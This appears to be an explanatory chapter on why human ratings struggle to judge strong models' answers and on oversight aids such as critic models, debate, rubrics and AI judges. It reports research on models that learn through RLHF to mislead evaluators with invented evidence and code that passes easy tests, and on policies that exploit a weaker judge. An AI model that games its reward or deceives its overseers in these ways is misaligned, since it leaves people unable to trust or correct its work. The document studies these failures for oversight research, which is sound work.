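A single number can reflect accuracy, completeness and tone together if it represents the judgment of one person with consistent preferences. If that person can rank a set of responses from best to worst, we can always assign scores that reproduce the ranking, however many qualities went into it. Someone choosing between two flats similarly combines rent, light and distance from work into one overall preference. The score doesn't explain the choice, but training only requires a way to tell which response to make more likely.

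A verdict on the whole response fails to capture overall quality when people weigh the individual qualities differently. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. It covers more of the post, but she never quite expresses the first doubt. The other says only that she thinks she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the story. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

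The Bradley–Terry model turns a 4–3 split into a score gap of 0.29 in favour of the first summary. The gap would be the same if all seven labellers had found the two summaries nearly equal, so it doesn't reflect that some people care more about accuracy and others about coverage. The policy will learn a slight preference for coverage for all users. Separate rewards for each type of error would keep the two qualities apart, but someone would then have to choose how to weight them.

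A single score also can't reflect a quality that the labellers didn't check. This is a minor problem for short summaries of Reddit posts, because the labeller has the whole post on the screen and can compare every claim with it. The score for such a summary is a reasonable stand-in for its overall quality, as long as training doesn't optimize for it too heavily. Factual answers are harder to check, because the labeller has to spend time looking up evidence elsewhere. A developer who cares about factual accuracy should therefore measure it separately, using people who have the time and sources to check it.

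## Why is it hard for people to rate a strong model's answers?

A weak model's answers often have faults that a labeller can see at once, without taking time to look up evidence, such as a garbled sentence or a question left unanswered. A strong model's answers have fewer of these faults, so the labeller's choice depends more on differences that are small or hard to spot.

Suppose a tenant asks whether she can end her lease early, and a model writes two answers. Both might be correct, with one slightly better organised. One might overlook a clause in her lease that requires 60 days' notice, and a lawyer would notice the mistake but she wouldn't. Or one might cite a law that doesn't exist, and she might prefer it because the citation makes it look better researched.

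Suppose people are comparing two answers to a legal question. If both answers are correct, asking enough people will show which one they slightly prefer. If one misses a relevant clause, asking a lawyer is more efficient than asking a crowd. If one cites an invented law that most people find convincing, asking more people only makes the wrong verdict more certain.

### Two good answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 2 means that each labeller picks the better response with probability $p=0.88$. If three people vote independently, the majority is right with probability

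$$p^2(3-2p)$$

which is 96%. With a gap of 0.2, each person is right 55% of the time and a majority of three is right 57% of the time. To make the majority right 95% of the time, the developer would need about 270 people.

That figure comes from the spread of the votes. Among $n$ people, the number who pick the better response averages $np$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For a 95% chance of a correct majority, the average has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above $n/2$, which gives

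$$n\approx\frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\frac12)^2}\approx\frac{10.8}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap and the last step holds for small gaps. Halving the gap quadruples the number of people. Real labellers also share instructions and habits, so their votes aren't fully independent and extra votes help less than this.

A developer rarely needs to know which response in a particular pair is better, though. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once, so it can pick up a slight preference, such as one for direct openings, from a single vote on each of many pairs. It needs many pairs because a vote between closely matched responses gives little information. If either response is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a vote at a gap of 2 gives 0.47 bits of information about which it is. A vote at a gap of 0.2 gives 0.007 bits, less than a sixtieth as much.

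When a rater prefers the slightly worse of two similar answers, the mistake does little harm to a user who receives that answer. But training can magnify any weak preference, including a mistaken one, so the policy may write that kind of answer much more often, though each one would still be only slightly worse.

The gaps in quality between a model's answers seem to shrink as the model improves. In the summarisation study, labellers agreed less often on pairs from the human-feedback model than on pairs from the supervised models. Subasic and colleagues found that their annotators struggled to rank two reasonable replies, and concluded that people treat reasonableness as a yes-or-no quality. If people really have no preference, $p$ is 0.5 and more votes won't identify a better answer, but the developer doesn't need to identify one.

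### Differences that only an expert notices

The votes can look just as close when one answer is much worse. Suppose that one labeller in ten notices the missing notice clause and the other nine toss a coin. The chance of picking the better answer is then

$$0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$$

which is the same as for two nearly equal answers with a gap of 0.2. A reward model trained on these votes will treat the missing clause as a trivial fault, although it could cost the tenant two months' rent. A crowd of 270 would probably identify the better answer, but so would one lawyer. If nobody in the crowd knows to look for the clause, even a crowd of a million won't help.

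In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) argue that when a summary of a scientific paper leaves out the difficult parts, a non-scientist may find it admirably clear while a researcher in the field finds it oversimplified and false. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study reached high agreement after discussion, but Hagendorff and Fabi doubt that this reflects better judgement, because psychologists have known since the 1930s that people in groups tend to conform.

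The best evidence on experts judging professional work comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and journalism. Many tasks came with reference files, and the finished work could be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a technical drawing. For 220 of these tasks, experts from the same occupation compared models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect. Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name.

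The experts spent an average of over an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had agreed about as often on Reddit summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. So relevant experience and an hour's work did not produce unusually high agreement.

Some of the disagreement probably came from pairs of similar quality. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how serious the failure was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including the roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". A labeller comparing two such pieces of work can't tell beforehand whether an hour of checking will reveal a dangerous error or only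 a difference in taste.

### Experts and ordinary readers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that two screened experts judging the same pair of responses gave different verdicts half the time. The data came from MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers.

Jha then picked out the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups still named opposite winners on 9.2% of them. That sounds like an effect of expertise, but ordinary disagreement between individuals could produce the same figure. Suppose every rater, expert or not, picks the better response with probability 0.82. If we ignore ties, two unanimous pairs of raters will name opposite winners with probability

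$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)^2}$$

which is about 9%. With only two experts per item, the dataset offers no way to compare one pair of experts with another.

Jha also found that the two groups disagreed between 48% and 51% of the time, whether the models were closely matched or far apart. This suggests that small gaps between answers don't explain most of the disagreement. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because even models that are far apart can give similarly good answers to an easy question.

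The disagreements mostly cancelled out in the overall results, and both groups put the six models in the same order. But Jha estimates that with ten evenly spaced models, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. He suspects that training a reward model on individual verdicts is riskier than using them to rank models, though he didn't test this. A reward model also averages over many pairs, so random disagreements should partly cancel out, but a consistent difference between the groups would remain.

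Fiction provides a clearer example of a consistent difference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three language models and writers with a master's degree in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of degree and 516 other college-educated readers then chose between a human excerpt and a machine-written one, without knowing which was which.

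When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, which corresponds to choosing the machine's excerpt about 27% of the time. The general readers chose it about 57% of the time and hardly agreed with one another beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

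The gap between expert and lay readers narrowed when the machine's writing improved. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, experts preferred its excerpts for quality 58% of the time and lay readers 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a very similar experiment, which may share some of this data, and counts majority votes. By that measure, the gap fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise machine writing.

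We can't conclude that the general readers were wrong, because there is no correct answer about which excerpt is better. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own, and they may have shared a taste learnt on similar courses. Still, a developer who trained a model on the general readers' choices would have taught it to write prose that the trained readers disliked.

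Emotional support is also hard for non-experts to rate. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers' ratings of empathy agreed only weakly with experts' (median kappa 0.33) and were generally more generous. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed well on how far a response soothed someone (0.80) or helped them see a situation differently (0.69), but less well on how far it endorsed their view (0.40). For pairs of lay readers, the figures were 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, but these come from a different statistic. Much of the experts' agreement may come from training in the same framework, and that framework may not identify what actually helps.

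### The price of an expert

Patwardhan and colleagues' experts took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work the first time they saw the task, which costs \$86 at median wages for their occupations. At that rate, 270 verdicts on one close pair would cost about \$23,000. One verdict on each of 65,000 pairs, the number of comparisons Stiennon and colleagues released, would cost \$5.6 million and take 118,000 hours, or roughly 60 years of full-time work for one person.

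Those sums are probably too low, because the experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study were more experienced than the typical worker earning the median wage. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to \$500 an hour for cancer specialists, on tasks that can take several hours. At that rate, even one hour for each of 65,000 comparisons would cost \$32.5 million.

Expert annotators can be scarce as well as expensive. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), seven practitioners said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly, although they considered experts the gold standard. A developer can hire thousands of people within days to compare holiday itineraries, but may struggle to find even a few specialists in a rare cancer who have an afternoon free.

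Using a language model as the judge would be much cheaper, but models don't reliably reproduce expert verdicts. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave frontier models the same comparisons of medical answers as human specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists' ranking was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, and a panel of models scored −0.067. Jha tested three smaller open models on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

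### When the worse answer looks better

Hiring experts helps if their extra knowledge reveals the fault. But RLHF can also unintentionally teach a model to hide its faults from raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known right answers, so they could check whether an answer was correct separately from whether people believed it was.

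In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, a model had to write a program to solve a problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the other used one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

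People then judged outputs on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 freelancers who judged the reading task had three minutes per question, and the ten students who judged the programming task had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more when they were right.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
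|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs people thought correct, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| People's error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

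In both reading experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from below half to well above it, so adding raters can make a majority vote more likely to accept a wrong answer. If every wrong answer were equally convincing, then with the task-specific reward, a majority vote among three people would accept a wrong answer 37% of the time before RLHF and 72% after. With 25 people, the rate would be about 18% before and 94% after. In practice, some wrong answers fool nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, so adding raters would make less difference than this.

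Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors when judging the model's answers after RLHF. They didn't put in less effort, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy did improve, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward therefore seems to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

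One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. After RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with invented quotations full of figures, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model before RLHF also invented evidence, but it was often irrelevant or nonsensical, so people could dismiss it.

After RLHF, the model's programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one case, a wrong program passed every test the evaluators had devised but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program was also wrong and passed 58.3% of the full set, but people could see the mistake because the code was clearer.

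It's unclear how much of this applies to a modern assistant. People had three minutes, which is too short to read passages that would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. In programming, the reward depended only on the two easiest tests, so it's not surprising that training produced programs that passed easy tests and failed hard ones. People also judged one output at a time. If they had compared a wrong argument with a correct one, they might have noticed the contradiction and known what to check. Still, Chatbot Arena voters are often in a hurry too, and the reward model built on their votes was not designed to mislead anyone.

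### Persuasion by frontier models

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how convincing strong models can be. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or a model that tried to persuade them.

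The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the models moved people 4.6 points further still. In a separate experiment on charity donations, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

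The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

People were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). The feeling of having learnt a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

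Rating an answer is a different task from being persuaded, however. These models were told to change people's minds, and nobody asked those people to compare two answers or check a claim. A labeller who has the sources open and is told to look for errors should do better. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points between five and ten months later. But labellers give their verdicts straight away, and if they judge an answer by how informative it feels, they will reward a long list of claims whether or not the claims are true. Weaker models already benefited from labellers' preference for length and confidence.

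### Where people can still judge

Many requests don't raise these problems. Someone who asks for a birthday message to a friend, or a packing list for a week in Rome, can read two responses in a minute and say which they prefer. No expert has the authority to overrule their choice of birthday message.

Experts and ordinary users sometimes agree even on sensitive subjects. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated language models' answers higher than those of licensed therapists. The ratings covered qualities any reader can judge, such as how clear, encouraging and respectful an answer was, so they are weaker evidence of whether the advice would help.

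Judging can also stay much easier than doing the work. The tasks in GDPval's open set took professionals 404 minutes and cost \$361 on average, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost \$86. Experts estimated the working times themselves, while software recorded the reviewing times, so the comparison isn't exact. But the work took nearly four times as long as the review, so reviewing would still be faster even if the estimates were quite wrong.

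Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that a professional who reviews GPT-5's attempt at each task, and redoes the task whenever the attempt is worse than human work, is only 1.12 times as fast as one who does every task from scratch. With the weaker GPT-4o, whose work needs redoing more often, the professional is slower than when working alone. The calculation leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

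People judge very consistently when they are told what to check. In *MKA* (2026), another test of professional tasks, three human raters judged whether each piece of work met specific criteria, such as giving a calculated value within a set tolerance. They agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance. This suggests that experts disagree about overall quality less because they can't check facts than because they choose different things to check and weigh faults differently.

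### Proofs that few people can check

So far, researchers using small models have found that people accept wrong answers to timed reading questions and programming problems more often after RLHF. For professional work, fiction and emotional support, they have found that people disagree about which answers are good, sometimes with experts on one side and everyone else on the other, but this doesn't show who is mistaken. Researchers also expect people to have difficulty rating answers about frontier research, but there is little direct evidence of this yet.

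Mathematics shows why people expect a strong model's answers to be hard to rate. Suppose a model writes 700 manuscripts, each claiming a new theorem. Some include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The rest have only ordinary written proofs, any of which could contain an error.

A labeller choosing between two of the ordinary proofs would need to specialize in that branch of mathematics, and might need weeks to find a gap in one line. At one week per manuscript, one referee would take more than 13 years to read all 700. A proof in Lean removes most of that work, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Lean also can't show which of two correct results is more interesting.

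In a small test for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of reports from automated research projects. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert more often than two experts agreed with each other, and it matched the experts' majority on eight of the ten pairs. The researchers concluded that these comparisons are hard even for experts. But the test had only ten pairs and no independent check on which reports were right, so it can't show whether experts disagreed because two reports were equally good or because most of them missed an error in one.

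Large software projects, policy advice and scientific plans that take months to test could be at least as hard to judge, because a serious fault may appear only after someone has acted on the answer. Wen and colleagues believe their result could extend to open-ended questions and professional programming, but they did not test either.

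## What helps people judge answers they could not have written?

A labeller who can't judge a long legal memo may still be able to judge one paragraph of it, or whether someone else's objection to it is sound. Researchers have tried asking people easier questions like these. They have also tried having a program or a second language model judge the response instead of a person.

### Summarising a novel in pieces

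A labeller would have to read a novel to compare two summaries of it. In their 2021 project on summarising books, Wu and colleagues estimated that this would cost more than 50 times as much per example as their method, in which people judge only summaries of short texts.

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarises each one in up to 128 tokens. A book has about 200 passages on average. The program then joins the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This leaves about 20 summaries, which are condensed in the same way until there is one summary of the whole book. Most books take four rounds. At each step, the model also receives as many of its earlier summaries from the same round as will fit, as context for the story.

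People check each summary only against the text the model had to summarise. In the second round, that text is itself made up of summaries, so people read at most about 1,700 tokens instead of the 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of the novel that those summaries cover. They treat any mistake in those summaries as true.

Wu and colleagues tested the finished summaries on 40 of the most popular books of 2020. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, a version of GPT-3, scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

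Unlike GPT-3, a current model could process a whole novel at once, and it would write better summaries. But people read no faster than they did in 2021, so developers who want people to judge book summaries still have a reason to split the task.

Some of the failures came from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who read only that passage might well approve the summary.

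A detail can also seem trivial until much later, like a clue in a detective story. If each of the four rounds kept a clue 80% of the time, that clue would reach the final summary only 41% of the time. A theme can disappear even sooner if, for example, a character's resentment builds through dozens of small remarks, since no single remark may seem important enough to include in the summary of its passage. The final summaries often read like lists of events, and people rated them well below the summaries from any single step.

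More human judgement in the later rounds did not solve this. A model trained only on summaries of each book's opening passages, and one summary of those summaries, did about as well as a model trained on every round. Wu and colleagues weren't sure why.

Splitting makes invented facts easier to catch, because a reader who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it back through the rounds to a passage of the book. Omissions are harder to catch, because the reader doesn't know what to look for. The method therefore seems better suited to checking citations in a legal memo than to judging whether the memo overlooks the best argument.

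### Asking a second model to find the faults

A model can give the labeller a list of possible faults to use when judging the whole response. This should help if checking a fault is easier than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a summary of a story about a quiet king describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. A model's critique points out that the summary should mention the video game setting. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so a labeller who missed this can reread it and see that the critique is right.

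Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list every fault they could find in summaries of long passages. Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that another labeller had planted. Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those who also saw up to eight critiques from a model found it 45% of the time. The critiques added little to the time they took. They also made labellers stricter, lowering the average rating of summaries the model had written from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

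The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of criticisms from labellers without help and 71% from labellers with it, so the help hardly changed the share of false alarms. But labellers with help made more criticisms. By these figures, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

OpenAI later tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. They used RLHF, with people ranking critiques instead of programs. For most of the training data, a contractor first put a subtle bug into a program and described it, so the contractor had a specific bug to look for in each critique. Without planted bugs, contractors agreed less about which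 critiques were better, and critics trained on their rankings were worse.

In one case, a user wanted a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check. This flaw is easy to miss, but a reader can readily confirm it once it has been pointed out.

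CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs ChatGPT made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

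$$r(c)+\lambda\, n(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of passages it criticises, and $\lambda$ sets how much a longer list is worth. They don't know which value of $\lambda$ would produce the best training data for RLHF.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than contractors working alone. The edited critiques covered about as many of the real problems as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques people wrote without help. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so their main contribution was to filter the model's suggestions.

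McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When second reviewers saw "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critiques may not explain the whole difference, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. A careful reviewer might have marked more of those answers down even without reading the critiques.

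None of this shows that critiques lead to a better model. To test that, McAleese and colleagues would have had to run RLHF both with and without critiques, which they considered too expensive. If every labeller relies on the same critic, they may all miss the same kind of bug, and the policy can learn to exploit that.

A critic may also fail to mention a fault it could detect. Saunders and colleagues' models could both estimate whether an answer was flawed and write critiques of it. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the critiques were catching up with the estimates. A model might therefore rate some legal advice as probably wrong without giving the labeller any objection to check.

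### Hearing both sides

Another way to draw out objections is to have two copies of a model argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2018. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one, so the honest side would usually win.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for a randomly assigned answer, so the adviser is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate with such an adviser than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes with the adviser arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

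In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser. It had scientific sources to cite, and participants could question it.

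*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

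| Study | Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, most of the harm from the single adviser came when it was wrong and the participant was right. Participants gave up the correct answer in about half of those cases. Debate protected people with mainstream views especially well, as they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. For sceptical participants, debate's advantage over the adviser was under five points and could easily be due to chance.

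The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues report is less impressive than it looks. Their percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people answering correctly after the debate, and the same number of people guessing by coin toss would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the group with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve. The debates corrected more people than they misled, but the group still judged the question poorly.

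Group votes did somewhat better, as the table shows. Discussion didn't help. People who talked in small groups after the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, and 74% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct. A developer could train on only the most confident verdicts, but a threshold of 85 would raise accuracy by just one more point and discard almost three-quarters of the data.

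These experiments may also compare debate with the wrong alternative. When an adviser is wrong half the time, a person who always agrees with it scores 50%. But a real assistant is usually right, and if it answers 90% of questions correctly, a person who always agrees scores 90%, far above anyone in the table. Always agreeing is still useless for RLHF, because it gives wrong answers the same approval as right ones, and training depends on whether people can pick out the wrong 10%.

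*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used this more realistic setting. The researchers told 192 participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and chose questions on which it scored 75%. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people searched online to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

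Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that these people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 that compared debate with three other ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse as the gap in ability grew.

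Most of this evidence comes from questions with one true and one false answer. If a labeller is choosing between two birthday messages, the debaters have no false answer to expose, and the more persuasive debater may win.

### A list of things to check

An expert can also write down what a good answer needs to contain before anyone sees the responses. A rubric for the question about ending a lease early might give five points for mentioning the 60-day notice clause, five for citing only laws that exist, and two for telling the tenant what to do next. A language model then checks each response against the list, and the reward is the share of the points that the response earns:

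$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. An answer that misses the notice clause but meets the other two criteria gets 7/12, or 0.58.

Writing a rubric makes better use of a lawyer's time than comparing responses does, because the rubric applies to every response the policy writes to that question, while a comparison covers only two. Specific criteria also leave less room for disagreement, as the raters in *MKA* showed. And the lawyer decides in advance that the missing clause matters, so the reward no longer depends on whether a labeller notices it.

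The criteria won't catch problems the lawyer didn't think of. An answer could get full marks on all three and still advise the tenant to stop paying rent. The policy also learns to do the minimum that satisfies the list, for example by mentioning the notice clause without explaining how it affects the tenant. Faults in tone and order are hard to anticipate too. The bad message to Sam contained every fact that a rubric would probably require.

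Scores on separate criteria also have to be weighted. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the weights from data. They used ten automated judges, each with a rubric for one quality such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained a small network to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. The network explained 58% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average of the scores and 35% for the best single judge.

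A language model, rather than people, produced those ratings while playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so differences between the characters caused some of the unexplained variation. When the researchers averaged the characters' ratings, they could explain about 70% of the variation. They didn't train a model to write better answers, so the result only concerns how well separate scores add up to an overall rating, not what happens when a policy optimises them.

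The judge for harmlessness was among those that contributed least to the predictions, possibly because hardly any of the answers were harmful. A score that barely varies can't predict much, even if it measures something important. If a developer dropped the criterion because of its low contribution, the policy might start to produce harmful answers that the original data did not contain.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

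For some tasks, nobody needs to judge the response. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare it with the model's answer and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it can run tests on what the model writes. People still write the problems, answers and tests, but they don't have to follow the model's reasoning, so the model can become much better than they are at these tasks.

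Developers, including those of R1 and Mellum2, report using this method. Its weakness is that passing the check may be easier than doing the task, as it was for Wen and colleagues' programming model.

Open-ended writing has no single correct answer. Even with a good reference answer, rewarding only exact matches works poorly for long texts. If the policy gives each token in a 100-token reference a probability of 0.9, it reproduces the whole text with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about once in 38,000 attempts. Almost every attempt gets a reward of 0, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

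Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, looked for a reward that would work for both short and long answers. The model first writes out some reasoning $z$, and the reward is the log probability that it then gives to the reference answer $a^\star$:

$$R=\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$$

In the example, this is $100\log 0.9$, or −10.5. The reward rises whenever better reasoning makes the reference more likely, even if the model would almost never write it word for word.

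On mathematics with short answers, training on the log probability of a reference answer did as well as exact matching or slightly better. On general instructions and written proofs, exact matching failed completely, and the log probability did only as well as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The models' reasoning also shrank to almost nothing on these tasks, and forcing them to keep it made the results worse. Without the reasoning, this training is much the same as supervised fine-tuning and brings back the usual problems of imitation.

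### When a model makes the comparison

Developers can train a model on open-ended writing without human verdicts by having another language model judge the responses, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge may compare two responses, as a labeller would, or score one at a time. This method works for any prompt and costs little, but the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, especially if the judge is the weaker model.

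In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge didn't see the correct answers, but the researchers could use them to check the trained model's real accuracy.

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the policy had learnt to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also act as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critic's argument, then voted eight times. If it voted six times to accept the solution, the policy received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one's reward could rise only if the other's fell.

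| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72.6% |
| Model judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the model judge and the correct answers, which is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the fact that, with a critic, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters a great deal for tasks without an answer key, because the developer can't see the peak and doesn't know when to stop.

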